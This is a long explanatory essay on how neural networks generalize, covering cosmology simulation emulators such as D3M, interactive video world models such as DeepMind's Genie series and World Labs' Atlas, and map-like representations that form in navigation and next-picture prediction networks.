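The Simons Foundation wrote that the training simulations came from "one of the highest-accuracy models available", but Siyu He and colleagues describe FastPM, which produced them, as an approximate scheme that quickly approaches the accuracy of a full N-body simulation. The 2.8% therefore measures how far D3M is from a good approximation, and the difference from an exact calculation could be larger. *Fast and Accurate Non-Linear Predictions of Universes with Deep Learning* (Alves de Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2020), written by a team that included two of D3M's creators, later described the achievement as learning to run "fast approximate simulations".

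A more important omission from the press release is that D3M's input contained information about the new universes. For each one, D3M received a rough prediction, the Zel'dovich approximation, already calculated with the correct parameters. This approximation depends on both A_s and Ω_m, as the paper states when it reports the finding. The press release correctly stresses that D3M had never received training data in which the parameters varied, but a reader could easily conclude from this that D3M had no information about the new universes.

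The elephant comparison is therefore misleading. A closer one would be a program that learned to sharpen blurred photographs of cats and dogs and was then given a blurred photograph of an elephant. It would still be useful to know that the program sharpened the trunk correctly, but it could do so without having learned about trunks, because the blurred photograph already shows one.

### How unfamiliar were the inputs?

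A_s measures the variance of the early ripples, which is the average of their squared size, so their size grows with the square root of A_s. Zel'dovich displacements are proportional to the ripples. Raising A_s to 1.8 times its usual value therefore multiplies the length of every arrow in the input by √1.8 ≈ 1.34, and lowering it to 0.2 times multiplies the length by √0.2 ≈ 0.45, so the arrows D3M receives vary only threefold in length across this ninefold range in A_s.

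The set-up suggests that the training boxes included many regions as dense or as sparse as most of those in the universes with larger early ripples, though He and colleagues do not make this estimate. The early ripples follow a bell curve, so about 0.27% of locations in the training universes lie more than three standard deviations from the average density, as estimated with the Zel'dovich approximation. When the ripples are 34% larger, about 2.5% of locations lie beyond the same threshold. But the 8,000 training boxes, with 32,768 particles each, contain 262 million locations, and 0.27% of those is about 700,000. Neighboring locations resemble one another, so the number of independent examples is smaller, but still large.

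The training data are sparse only at extreme densities. All the training boxes together would contain about 150 locations more than five standard deviations from the average density, whereas each new box would contain about six. This problem does not arise with the lower A_s, because almost every location has a density that was common in training.

The overlap explains D3M's success only if the right correction for a particle depends mainly on its surroundings. A whole box in which every arrow is 34% longer than usual, or less than half as long, would be very unusual in training, even if each location in it resembles many in the training data.

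Results from a later network support this. Jamieson, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Field Level Neural Network Emulator for Cosmological N-body Simulations*, tested their network on universes whose early density ripples departed from the bell curve in several ways, and its errors did not systematically increase. They called this unsurprising, because the network had met "an enormous diversity of density environments" in training and gravity works the same way in all of them.

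They also make a point that better explains the A_s results. In the standard cosmological model, once distances are in suitable units, Ω_m is the only parameter that affects how gravity turns a given input into structure. The others affect only the input. So if A_s changes while Ω_m stays fixed, the correct output for any given input stays the same. D3M could therefore handle these universes without learning a new rule, as long as its approximation to the old one held for larger and smaller arrows.

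Ω_m is different because it affects the rule itself, and D3M does not receive it. If two universes with different Ω_m had the same Zel'dovich input, D3M would give the same answer for both, and at least one would be wrong. But the effect is weak, at least at first. By a standard approximation, the size of the second-order correction for a given Zel'dovich displacement is proportional to Ω_m^(−1/143), so lowering Ω_m from 0.3089 to 0.1 changes the correction by less than 1%. The difference can matter more in dense regions and on small scales, but D3M's grid points were about 19 million light-years apart, too coarse to resolve these.

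### The large scales come out right by design

Alves de Oliveira and colleagues replaced FastPM with full N-body simulations and halved the distance between grid points. They trained the network on 180 simulations with the same cosmological parameters, then tested it on 2,000 universes in which all five parameters of the standard model varied.

Alves de Oliveira and colleagues also changed the architecture to help the network generalize. The network adds its input to its output, so it has to learn only the difference between the Zel'dovich approximation and the truth. On large scales that difference is close to zero in any universe, because matter there is still nearly uniform. They say their network is accurate on large scales "by design", including in universes with unfamiliar parameters. Good agreement at those scales is therefore not evidence that the network has learned any physics.

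The evidence that the network generalizes is stronger on smaller scales. In some of the new universes, it was about as accurate as in familiar ones. It was also more accurate than COLA, a fast approximate N-body method that, unlike the network, is given the cosmological parameters. But Alves de Oliveira and colleagues claim very good generalization only for universes where ordinary matter is a small fraction of all matter.

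Jamieson and colleagues found a likely reason when they tested a similar network trained on only one set of parameters. Sound waves in the early universe left faint, regular ripples in the distribution of matter, and the shape of these ripples depends on the fraction of matter that is ordinary. Because the network was trained on only one value of that fraction, it could not preserve the ripples' shape in universes where the value was very different. When there is little ordinary matter, the ripples are weak, so getting their shape wrong causes less error.

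### Spheres and waves with known answers

Testing a network on more simulated universes shows how accurate it is but reveals little about what it has learned. In *Simple lessons from complex learning*, Jamieson, Li and colleagues (2022) instead tested a successor of D3M on problems simple enough for physicists to solve or closely approximate by theory. The network had trained on 180 N-body simulations with one set of parameters. All of them started from random ripples of many sizes, and none resembled a lone sphere or a single wave.

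The first test used 24 spheres, each uniformly denser or emptier than its surroundings. Gravity makes a dense sphere collapse and an empty one expand, and a single equation gives the density each should reach. The network came close to the exact answers, collapsing one sphere to roughly 20 times the average density. Its predictions were slightly off for the densest and emptiest spheres, mostly because of their sharp edges, and the agreement improved when the team measured only the inner 80% of each sphere's radius.

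The next test used single waves, in which particles are displaced back and forth in a regular pattern. The Zel'dovich approximation is exactly right here, so the network should add no correction. For waves running along one side of the box, the network's final amplitudes were within 1% of the simulations' when fewer than 16 wavelengths fitted into the box, and within 3% at 16. It was less accurate for shorter waves. It also did well on some waves steep enough that streams of particles had crossed, where perturbation theory breaks down.

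Two waves that run in different directions interact and produce new ones. To second order, the strength of this effect is proportional to 1 − cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the two directions. Waves running in the same direction produce nothing new, and waves at 45 degrees interact half as strongly as waves at right angles. Jamieson and colleagues tested both 45 and 90 degrees, and the network reproduced the overall pattern of new waves. The new waves were too weak when one of the original waves was too long to fit into the region the network can process at once, and too strong when one was very short.

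All of these waves are longitudinal, meaning that the particles move along the direction the wave travels and bunch together, as air does in a sound wave. In a transverse wave, the particles move sideways and never bunch, so gravity has no excess of matter to amplify and the wave soon settles at a nearly constant size. N-body simulations normally leave transverse waves out of their starting conditions because these waves either fade away or amount to a relabeling of the particles.

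The network failed completely on transverse waves. It made them grow exactly as longitudinal waves do, and it added other waves, some of them longitudinal, that should not have been there.

Jamieson and colleagues expected this failure, and it matters little in practice because the simulations that cosmologists want to imitate do not contain these waves. But it shows that the network's successes did not come from learning the law of gravity. An N-body program calculates the pull of matter on matter, and that one law gives the right result for both kinds of wave, so a network that had learned it would have passed both tests. This one had learned what gravity does to the kind of starting conditions in its training data, which is still a good deal more than memorizing examples.

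### Single waves, pairs and triples

The explanation that Jamieson and colleagues offer starts from the fact that any pattern of ripples is a sum of waves. Let Φ₊(k) be the initial amplitude of the wave k, where k stands for its direction and wavelength. Leaving out some details, the final amplitude is

Φ(k) = G₁Φ₊(k) + ∫G₂Φ₊(k₁)Φ₊(k₂) + ∫G₃Φ₊(k₁)Φ₊(k₂)Φ₊(k₃) + …

The first term describes how each wave grows by itself. The second adds up what every pair of waves contributes to wave k, the third does the same for triples, and so on. The weights G₁, G₂ and G₃, which physicists call Green's functions, set the strength of each contribution. They depend on gravity and on how the universe expands, but not on which waves a particular universe starts with.

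A random field contains an enormous number of pairs and triples of waves, so training on random fields gives a network many examples from which to approximate the weights. A lone pair of waves is then a simple case of what those fields contain in combination. Transverse waves have their own weights, which the network could not learn because no training example included such waves.

The same reasoning fits D3M's results. When A_s rises to 1.8 times its usual value, the single-wave terms grow by a factor of 1.34, the pair terms by 1.8 and the triple terms by about 2.4, while the weights stay the same. A network that had approximated the weights would therefore adjust to the change without being given A_s. 2LPT includes only the single and pair terms, so its error should grow as later terms become more important, and it rose from 9.3% to 15.5%. D3M's error rose only from 2.8% to 3.9%, which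 suggests that it had also learned much of the later terms' contribution.

This is the best available answer to Ho's puzzle and strong evidence of generalization within one family of starting conditions, but it has gaps. Jamieson and colleagues tested a successor to D3M with a finer grid and a different training target. Their simple cases mainly check the single and pair terms. They also examined the network's outputs, not its activations, so the series describes what the network computes, but not how it does so or where in the network the weights might be.

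### Giving the network the parameters

Since D3M, designers have disagreed about whether to give a network the cosmological parameters directly. Jamieson and colleagues' *Field Level* emulator, published in 2023, receives Ω_m. Each layer converts it into multipliers for the filters, so the network can apply a slightly different correction in each universe. The emulator trained on 1,757 universes with different parameters, and its errors varied much less between universes than those of the similar network without Ω_m. However, that network had trained on only one set of parameters, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of receiving Ω_m from that of more varied data.

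The emulator did worst in universes with strong ripples and little matter. Particles there travel unusually far, and the right correction depends on a wider region than the network can take in. An early version with a smaller field of view did worse than COLA in the most extreme cases. Predicting a particle's correction from its surroundings therefore works only if the network's field of view is wide enough.

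Jamieson, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Field-level Emulation of Cosmic Structure Formation with Cosmology and Redshift Dependence*, added a second input, the growth factor, which specifies how far structure has developed at a given time. The new network can predict the universe at any time since it was a quarter of its present size. It calculates the particles' velocities from how fast its predicted displacements change, so the two always agree. In one test universe near the edge of the training range, with a high Ω_m and weak ripples, it slightly underestimated structure on the largest scales. The error was below 1%, but Jamieson and colleagues take it as a sign of the network's limits in extrapolation. The Zel'dovich input is already accurate on those scales, so the network's correction should have been close to zero. The network may have got this correction slightly wrong because few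 training examples had a similar Ω_m.

Jacobus, Tucci and Philcox (2026), in *Emulating Cosmic Structure Formation with a Lagrangian Neural Cellular Automaton*, supply all five parameters to a much smaller network. The network moves the particles in 32 steps, applying the same learned rule at each step. The rule depends only on a particle's near neighbors on the original grid, and it consists of polynomials that a person can inspect. It has about 4,000 learned terms, compared with about 3 million in Jamieson and colleagues' emulator. The smaller network is accurate to within 1% down to wavelengths of about 60 million light-years, while the larger emulator reaches about 30 million.

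Jacobus and colleagues built a lot of known physics into the small rule. They programmed in the growth of the Zel'dovich displacements and supplied the quantities that perturbation theory uses at second and third order. These quantities correspond to the pair and triple terms that D3M's successors had to learn from data. The network does not reproduce the motions inside clusters well, because clusters bring together matter from distant regions and the rule uses only near neighbors.

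In *TUNeS*, Kang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a network on only eight simulations and report errors of a few percent in the strength of structure at wavelengths of about 30 million light-years. This accuracy from so few simulations fits the view that even a handful contains a wide variety of dense and sparse regions.

*MG-NECOLA* (Orjuela-Quintana, Reyes and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest recent equivalent of the D3M experiment. Its network corrects fast, approximate simulations of universes with modified gravity, in which an additional force strengthens clustering, especially in sparse regions. The training simulations covered four strengths of that force and a single set of ordinary parameters. Like D3M, the network receives only a displacement field, but the simulation program that produces this field does receive the parameters.

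| Network | Cosmologies in training | Parameters the network receives |
|---|---|---|
| D3M | One | None |
| Alves de Oliveira and colleagues | One | None |
| Jamieson and colleagues, sphere and wave tests | One | None |
| Jamieson and colleagues, 2022 emulator | 1,757 | Ω_m |
| Jamieson and colleagues, 2024 emulator | 1,874 | Ω_m and growth factor |
| Jacobus and colleagues | A wide range | All five |
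| Orjuela-Quintana and colleagues | One, with four strengths of modified gravity | None |

Orjuela-Quintana and colleagues tested their network on 98 new parameter combinations, and on average it restored nearly the right amount of structure. This test was easier than D3M's because Ω_m ranged only from 0.25 to 0.35. They checked the results against another emulator, which they report is more than 95% accurate, so close agreement does not show that the network is accurate to 1%.

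A more informative test used ordinary gravity and neutrinos with mass. Such neutrinos weaken clustering, whereas the modified gravity in every training example strengthens it. The network's errors stayed below 4% compared with full simulations. Orjuela-Quintana and colleagues conclude that the network bases its corrections on local density patterns and has not just memorized an overall boost. This is plausible, although the input field already reflected much of the neutrinos' effect.

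The network was then tested on two universes that combined modified gravity with massive neutrinos. The fast simulation program was badly inaccurate for these universes and gave the network displacement fields with far too little structure. The network restored a substantial part of the missing structure but could not recover the correct result.

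## Video models that generate a world to walk through

Unlike D3M, which makes one prediction from one input, an interactive video model makes many predictions a second, and each becomes part of the input to the next. The user presses a key to walk forward or turn, and the model generates the picture that should follow. Researchers call such a system a world model, meaning one that predicts how an environment will look or change, often in response to actions. In a good one, the user can walk past a house, turn around and find it still there, even if the system stores no data on the house's shape or position.

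Google DeepMind's Genie series is the best-known example. *Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version in detail, but that version generated only flat, side-on games. DeepMind has disclosed far less about the later versions, which generate landscapes, so explaining them means reasoning from Genie 1 and from similar systems whose designers have published more.

### One frame at a time

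A video is a sequence of still pictures, or frames, x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. Let aₜ be the action that the user takes after seeing frame t. The model assigns a probability to each possible next frame, given the earlier frames and actions:

p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁).

The model draws one frame at random according to these probabilities, displays it, adds it to the list of earlier frames and waits for the next action. In principle, it can repeat this loop forever. A model like this is called autoregressive because it generates a sequence one step at a time, and each step depends on the earlier ones.

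Small errors build up from frame to frame. If a tree comes out 0.1% wider in each frame than in the last, at 24 frames per second it will be more than four times its original width after a minute. Parker-Holder and Fruchter say this accumulation is why generating a world frame by frame is usually harder than generating a whole video at once.

Genie 1 first compresses the video because predicting every pixel directly would be slow. A network called the tokenizer divides each 160 × 90 pixel frame into patches four pixels across and replaces each patch with one of 1,024 codes, known as tokens. Bruce and colleagues' training figures imply about 920 tokens per frame. Choosing among 1,024 codes takes 10 bits, so a frame shrinks from about 346,000 bits to about 9,200. The tokens also depend on earlier frames, so they can carry information about movement as well as appearance.

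A network called the dynamics model, which has 10.1 billion of Genie 1's 10.7 billion weights, predicts the tokens of the next frame. During training, Bruce and colleagues hid a random share of the input tokens, between half and all of them, and penalized the network by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct token. To generate a frame, the network fills in the tokens over 25 rounds, and the tokenizer's decoder then turns them into pixels.

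Both networks are transformers that reduce computation by restricting which tokens can exchange information. In one layer, a token exchanges information only with others in the same frame. In the next, it draws only on tokens at the same position in earlier frames. For 16 frames, this cuts the number of comparisons from about 217 million to 14 million. But a character who runs across the screen changes position, so the network has to combine several layers to follow the movement.

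Google DeepMind (2024) described Genie 2 as a latent diffusion model. It compresses video frames into latents, which are made of continuous numbers instead of codes from a fixed list. It generates new latents by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. The model still repeats the same loop of compressing, predicting and decoding frames.

### Working out the controls from video alone

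Bruce and colleagues trained Genie 1 on 6.8 million 16-second clips of platform games, about 30,000 hours in total, which they filtered from a larger collection of internet videos. The clips show what happened on screen but not which buttons the players pressed. A model trained only to continue these clips would give the user no controls.

Bruce and colleagues solved this by training a third network to infer the actions. Its encoder receives the frames so far and the next frame, and summarizes the change between them by choosing one of eight codes. Its decoder is trained to reconstruct the next frame from the earlier frames and the chosen code. Eight codes can't describe a whole picture, so training favors using them for whatever the earlier frames leave most uncertain. In a platform game, that is largely the player's action, such as running left or jumping.

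After training, Bruce and colleagues threw away most of this network and kept the eight codes. The user supplies a number from 0 to 7 in place of the encoder's choice. Nobody assigned meanings to the numbers, so the user has to learn what each one does by trying it. Each number has a consistent effect across different starting pictures, and Bruce and colleagues compare the process to learning the buttons on a new controller.

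The encoder sees the target picture during training, so its code might carry information about that picture instead of describing a movement, as with RayZer's estimated camera poses. But a choice among eight codes holds only three bits, which leaves much less room for such information than a camera pose made of continuous numbers.

Genie 1 also learned to produce parallax. In one example, the foreground moves farther than the middle ground, and the background hardly moves. With a real camera, this pattern depends on depth, but platform games imitate it by sliding flat layers past each other at different speeds. Genie 1 therefore needed only to learn which parts of a picture slide together and how fast. This is a useful regularity to have learned, but it is poor evidence of a three-dimensional model.

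Genie 1 could not keep a place consistent for long, because it took in only 16 frames at a time. Its videos ran at 10 frames per second, so its input no longer included anything that had been off screen for more than 1.6 seconds. It also generated only about one frame per second, which is too slow for normal play.

### What it takes to return to a place

In 2024, the companies Decart and Etched released Oasis, an imitation of the game Minecraft that retained too little of the frames it had generated. Willison reported in *Genie 2* that whenever the player looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground, Oasis replaced the surroundings with new ones. A likely reason is that once sky fills all the frames the model can still use, its input no longer distinguishes one place from another.

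Genie 2, which DeepMind announced that December, could redraw some parts of a world accurately after they had been out of view. *From Masks to Worlds* (2025), a survey of the field, calls Genie 2's spaces "quasi-3D". Genie 3 followed in August 2025 and ran in real time at 24 frames per second. Parker-Holder and Fruchter put its visual memory at up to one minute, or 1,440 frames.

Suppose the user faces a house, turns right to look at a lake and turns back half a minute later. To show the same house again, the model must still have information about it, connect the current view with that information and draw the house from the camera's current position. A conventional game engine does this with a map. It stores the house at fixed coordinates, tracks the camera's coordinates and calculates the view from there.

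A transformer can do without the map by using attention, the operation through which its tokens exchange information. From every stored token i, the network computes a key kᵢ, which serves as a label, and a value vᵢ, which holds the content to pass on. From the token it is now working on, it computes a query q. It then compares the query with every key:

weightᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d),

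where q·kᵢ is large if the query and the key match, and d is the number of entries in each. The result is the sum of the values multiplied by their weights. Suppose there are three stored tokens, one from the house and two from the lake, and that q·k/√d comes to 5 for the house and 1 for each of the others. The weights are then about 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, so nearly everything the network retrieves comes from the house.

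World Labs' technical report *Atlas* (2026) describes a working model of this kind, also called Atlas, that generates video and images. Atlas generates each frame from all the earlier ones, including any that a user supplied. It computes the keys and values of a finished frame once and reuses them for every later frame. These stored numbers serve as its memory and don't include a map.

Attention retrieves the right frames only if training has produced suitable queries and keys. Training could do this in at least two ways, one of which relies on overlap between frames. As the user turns back from the lake, a fence comes into view. Attention can then retrieve stored frames that show the fence next to the porch, and the model uses them to generate the porch. The porch in turn lets it retrieve frames that show the rest of the house.

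The other way is to keep track of direction. If the user turns 90 degrees right and later 90 degrees left, the turns cancel out. A network could add up the turns in its activations and include each frame's heading in that frame's keys. A query containing the current heading would then match frames from the last time the camera faced that way. Such a network would have a limited implicit 3D model, because some of its activations would work like coordinates even though no one designed them to.

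Turning away and back can't distinguish these possibilities, because a model could do well by roughly replaying its stored frames in reverse. A stronger test would have the user walk around the outside of a building and return to the starting point from the other side. Most views along the way don't overlap with the earliest frames, so the model would have to track its position or recognize the place from a new angle.

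DeepMind's published examples sound more like the easier test. In one, the trees beside a Greek temple stay the same over 40 seconds as they go in and out of view. In *Genie 3*, the news site Heise described another, in which a character paints a wall, turns away, and finds the paint in the same place after turning back. These examples support the first of the four claims, consistency. Researchers have used probes to study a separate question, whether depth can be read from a video model's activations.

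### Was the consistency planned?

Before Genie 3, OpenAI had claimed emergent consistency for Sora, a video model that generated clips from text. The company's February 2024 report, *Video generation models as world simulators*, stated that people and scenery moved consistently through three-dimensional space as the camera moved. OpenAI attributed this purely to scale, since the designers had built in nothing specific to 3D.

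The evidence consisted of example clips. OpenAI did not report measurements of 3D consistency at different scales or disclose the training data in detail, so outsiders could not tell how much of the effect came from scale and how much from the choice of videos. Sora's task was also easier than an interactive model's in one respect, because it generated all the frames of a clip together and could make the beginning and end consistent. An interactive model can't revise a frame the user has already seen.

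DeepMind said that Genie 3's consistency was emergent and, according to a TechCrunch report excerpted by Human Progress, that nobody had explicitly programmed its memory. "Not explicitly programmed" can mean three things, and each leads to a different verdict.

There is good evidence that Genie 3 has no 3D data structure. Parker-Holder and Fruchter contrast it with methods that need an explicit 3D representation, and in Google's *Ask a Techspert* a member of the Genie team says that no game engine runs in the background. It is unknown whether the training used 3D labels. The announcement doesn't describe the training data or architecture, so outsiders cannot rule out that the team trained Genie 3 on game-engine recordings labeled with exact camera positions.

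The third meaning, that nobody intended the ability, is very unlikely to be true. DeepMind had promoted Genie 2's memory eight months earlier, so the team already knew that such a model could redraw things that had gone out of view. Parker-Holder and Fruchter write that when a user revisits a place, a model "has to refer back to the relevant information from a minute ago". They give this as an example of what made real-time interaction difficult, and they list the solution among the project's technical breakthroughs.

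Genie 3's minute of memory is probably a deliberate design choice, because the model has to keep a minute's worth of information and search it in the time available to produce each frame. At 24 frames per second, that is about 42 milliseconds. If each frame took up 920 tokens, as in Genie 1, a minute of video would contain about 1.3 million tokens. Genie 3's frames have 64 times as many pixels as Genie 1's, so they probably need more tokens unless the compression is much stronger.

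Most plausibly, the designers gave Genie 3 access to its earlier output, and it learned during training what to retrieve and how to use it. If so, "emergent" is a fair word for what it learned. The team may also have been surprised by how well this worked, but DeepMind doesn't say so in either of its two statements.

Data Phoenix's *DeepMind's Genie 3* reaches a similar conclusion with slightly different reasoning. It argues that DeepMind did not mean that the model came up with consistency on its own, only that Genie 3 needs no earlier input, such as a video, for reference. The first claim seems right, but the second blurs the distinction between reference footage and 3D representations. Parker-Holder and Fruchter's contrast is about the latter. A model such as LVSM can receive ten photographs of a house and still have no explicit 3D model of it.

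### Keeping the space as well as the pictures

Other designers store the space directly. World Labs, a company that builds 3D world models, began with systems that generate a scene's geometry from a single picture and let the user move through it, as *From Masks to Worlds* describes. The company's product Marble outputs scenes made of 3D Gaussians, which software can convert into meshes for use in games.

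Once such a scene exists, returning to a place requires no memory of earlier frames. The software looks up the Gaussians in front of the camera and draws them, so the house will be in the same position even after an hour. A designer can also move a wall by changing its coordinates. But if the generator put the wall at the wrong depth, every view will repeat that error.

The main drawback of storing a scene as Gaussians is inflexibility. Parker-Holder and Fruchter argue that Genie 3's worlds are "far more dynamic and rich" because the model creates them frame by frame. A stored set of Gaussians describes a scene at one moment. If it starts to rain or a dog runs past, a separate method has to update the Gaussians, whereas a video model can generate the rain as part of the next frame. This is a reason to use video models for scenes that change a lot, though it doesn't mean they have to work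 without any record of space.

Several systems keep a record that falls between a plain set of past frames and a three-dimensional model. WorldMem, which Xiao and colleagues presented in 2025, stores earlier frames together with the camera's pose and the time, and uses these to find the frames relevant to the current view. The record contains no surfaces or volumes, but because it includes coordinates, the system doesn't have to infer from the pictures alone that the user has come back.

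Atlas works in a similar way. World Labs announced it in September 2026 as the basis for future versions of Marble. Each image in its memory can have a camera pose, which places the image in a shared three-dimensional space, and the user specifies the pose of the view to generate. In one World Labs demonstration, the user places two unrelated pictures at different positions, and Atlas generates doorways and hallways to connect them. In another, Atlas receives one ground-level photograph of a garden and produces an aerial view. It draws the garden accurately but makes up the buildings around it. Each additional photograph lets it replace some of the made-up parts with accurate ones.

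Although World Labs is known for explicit geometry, it has adopted posed images as its basic representation. It argues in the technical report that images impose little inductive bias, that they let the model train on abundant pictures and video, and that software can recover explicit 3D models from generated views when needed. Atlas-3D, a version with further training on depth data, predicts depth maps and Gaussians directly. These predictions were better when the model had first trained on images and video, which suggests that ordinary pictures had taught it something useful about depth. However, Atlas also receives camera poses, so it had some geometric help in learning about space.

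| System | What it keeps | How it finds the relevant part |
|---|---|---|
| Genie 1 | Tokens from the last 16 frames | Attention |
| Genie 3 | Information up to a minute old, in an undisclosed form | Undisclosed |
| WorldMem | Frames with camera poses and times | Attention guided by poses and times |
| Atlas | Images, usually with camera poses | Attention that takes poses into account |
| Marble | 3D Gaussians | Coordinates |

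Newer work continues to mix these approaches. *ArgsWorld* (2026) combines scenes made of 3D Gaussians with an autoregressive diffusion transformer, and *Matrix-Game 3.5* (2026) adds a "patch memory" to a real-time video model.

### Genie 4

*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the latest version on October 27, 2026. This version generates sound as well as pictures, and the user can type instructions during a session to change the weather, move the camera or add a character.

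Genie 4 also works with Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose AI models. According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page, Gemini's reasoning helps "maintain a simulation's coherence and continuity". In a robotics example, Gemini 4 Argon writes a plan and passes its steps to Genie 4 as captions while the simulation runs. Tejas Kulkarni, a research director at Google, expects more "hybrid world models" of this kind, in which Gemini writes code and text and Genie turns them into a simulation.

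This makes Genie 4's consistency harder to interpret. If Gemini stores a written note that a red boat lies behind the pier, the boat can reappear even if the video model has retained no information about it. The note would be a form of explicit memory, but in words rather than coordinates. DeepMind has not described how it divides the work between the models, so a boat that reappears in the right place is weaker evidence about the video model than it would have been in Genie 3.

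Reports also differ on how long Genie 4's worlds last. TechCrunch reported at launch that a scene stays consistent for up to two minutes, double Genie 3's limit, as quoted in Slashdot's *Google's Genie 4 World Model Adds Audio, More Realistic Worlds* (2026). DeepMind's page lists "around a minute" of continuous interaction. Parker-Holder and Fruchter had reported a few minutes of interaction and up to one minute of visual memory for Genie 3.

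Part of the confusion comes from comparing the length of a session, which is how long the user can keep playing, with the length of the memory, which is how far back the model can draw on what it generated. TechCrunch's "double" makes sense if the earlier limit was Genie 3's one-minute memory or the 60-second cap on worlds in its public version, but not if it was Genie 3's sessions of a few minutes. *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) introduced the public version that January.

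The figures still conflict, because nobody can see a scene stay consistent for two minutes in a one-minute session. The testers at launch may have had longer sessions than later users. DeepMind's figure is the better guide to the released product, because DeepMind developed it and its page already describes the release to subscribers, which TechCrunch's story treated as a future event. By that figure, Genie 4's sessions are shorter than its predecessor's were in the research preview. DeepMind doesn't explain why.

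The worlds are not fully stable even within a minute. DeepMind acknowledges that visual details and object permanence (the continued existence of things out of view) "can shift or drift over time". The drift becomes more noticeable in longer simulations, after several complex instructions and when the user moves around the scene. If Genie 4's memory is at least as long as Genie 3's, the information it needs should still be available throughout a one-minute session. The errors would then come from retrieving the wrong information or drawing it wrongly, and a longer memory alone would not fix them.

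## Maps that form inside networks trained to navigate or to predict what comes next

Outsiders cannot tell whether Genie tracks its camera's direction, but researchers have looked for similar spatial tracking in smaller networks. They trained these networks to reach a goal, predict the next picture or track their own position. Something like a map sometimes formed, even though none of these tasks involves drawing one.

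### Crossing a house blind

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents (programs that choose actions) to navigate virtual copies of real houses. An agent starts at a random spot and receives the coordinates of a goal, say 5 m north and 2 m west. It can move forward 0.25 m, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. It succeeds if it stops within 0.2 m of the goal in at most 2,000 steps.

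The agent's only sensor measures its own movement. The simulator adds up these measurements, so the agent always receives its position and heading relative to the start. It receives no direct information about walls, and can tell that it has hit one only because a step forward moves it less than usual.

The agent's network is recurrent, meaning that it carries a fixed set of numbers, its memory, from one step to the next:

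new memory = F(current observation, old memory).

Here F is the trained network, and the memory starts from zero on every journey. The agent learns by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a numerical reward, which it gets for approaching and reaching the goal. The network has no map-like component and receives no map during training.

In houses they had not trained in, the agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time. Wijmans and colleagues also scored how efficient the routes were. If the shortest route is 10 m and the agent walks 16 m, it scores 10/16, or 62.5%, and a failed attempt scores zero. The blind agents averaged 62.9%. An earlier agent with a depth camera, trained on a larger set of houses, scored 83.0%. A simple program that heads for the goal and follows any wall it meets scored only 46.0%, even when the researchers specified whether it should go left or right.

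These results required training in many houses. An agent trained in a single house, with the same coordinates every time, memorized the shortest routes. It always succeeded in that house but failed in all others.

### What the memory contains

Wijmans and colleagues tested how far back the agents' memory mattered by rebuilding it at each step from only the most recent observations. With one observation, the agents almost never succeeded. Their performance kept improving up to about 1,000 observations, by which time an agent has walked 89 m on average. A network used to a long memory might do badly with a short one just because it is unfamiliar, so the team also trained agents with a fixed memory limit. Even with 256 steps, the longest limit the team could train, these agents did worse than agents with no limit.

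The team then copied the final memory of an agent that had reached the goal into a second agent, which had been trained to use it and started from the same place. The second agent's routes scored 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first. About nine points of this 22-point gain had nothing to do with what the first agent had stored, because second agents given an empty memory, or one from an untrained network led along the same route, still scored roughly 72%.

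The remaining 13 points are still a substantial benefit, and the memory helped equally on the journey back from the goal to the start. The second agent left out the first one's detours, partly because the memory retained less about them, and sometimes cut through places the first had not visited. A separate network that decoded the first agent's past positions from its memory made larger errors for loops in the route. An agent could skip the loops without much of a map, but to take a shortcut through unvisited space it needs some information about where the open floor is.

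Wijmans and colleagues also trained a decoder to draw a floor plan from the agent's final memory, covering only the area within 2.5 m of its path. They scored each plan by dividing the area it shared with the real floor by the total area the two covered. The plans averaged 32.5%, against 12.5% for plans decoded from an untrained network's memory. Two equal areas that overlap by half score 33%, so these maps are informative but rough. Some of their content also came from the decoder's own training. When an agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew another parallel to it, as in a corridor.

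The experiments show that information about the layout can be read from the memory and that a network trained to use this information benefits from it. They are less direct evidence that the first agent uses its memory as a map, because the team did not alter the stored layout to see whether that agent changed its route to match.

The team found no conclusive evidence, however, that a decoder could recover a floor plan from the memories of agents with depth cameras. They suspect that vision allows easier strategies, so training is less likely to produce a map. This weakens one of the paper's larger conclusions, that implicit maps explain why networks without mapping components navigate so well, because most of those networks use vision.

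### Predicting the next picture

In *Automated construction of cognitive maps with visual predictive coding* (Gornet and Thomson, 2023), a neural network formed a map of a Minecraft world from images. The world measured 40 by 65 units and contained a cave, a forest and a river with a bridge. A program walked through it between random points and recorded images along the way. The network received a sequence of these images and had to predict the next one, without coordinates or any record of the program's movements.

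The network compresses each picture into a set of activations, uses attention to combine them with those from earlier pictures, and decodes the result into a prediction. After training this network, Gornet and Thomson trained a second one to estimate the walker's position from these activations. Its average error was 5.04 units, and more than 80% of its errors were below 7.3 units. Always guessing the middle of the map would give an average error of about 20 units if the walker visited every part equally often.

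They compared this network with an autoencoder that received one picture at a time. The autoencoder's pictures were more accurate, since its input is the picture it has to produce. But position could be predicted less accurately from its activations, with the 80% mark at 13.1 units. Two stretches of forest on either side of the water can look alike, and nothing in an autoencoder's training requires it to represent them differently.

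The second world was a ring of five rooms, colored red, green, red, blue and yellow, and the two red rooms were identical. The predictive network's activations distinguished the red rooms, but the autoencoder's did not. Gornet and Thomson prove that the autoencoder could not have distinguished them. If two different positions produce the same picture, a decoder that receives only the picture must give the same position for both, so at least one answer is wrong.

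They conclude that prediction is necessary for recovering such a map, but their proof concerns the network's input, not its training goal. The autoencoder failed because it saw only one picture at a time, and a different goal would not have helped. A network that reconstructs pictures from a whole sequence would have the information it needs. Training on prediction does encourage a network to use that information, because one red room leads to green and the other to blue, and the earlier pictures help tell them apart. The comparison was not a fair test of the training goal because it did not give both networks the same earlier pictures.

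This network also stores its map in a different place than the blind agents do. Gornet and Thomson trained and tested it in the same world, so its weights could hold a description of that world and its activations only had to indicate a position there. The blind agents had never been in their test houses, so they had to build up all their information about a layout in their activations. The blind agents' maps are therefore stronger evidence of a general ability to make maps.

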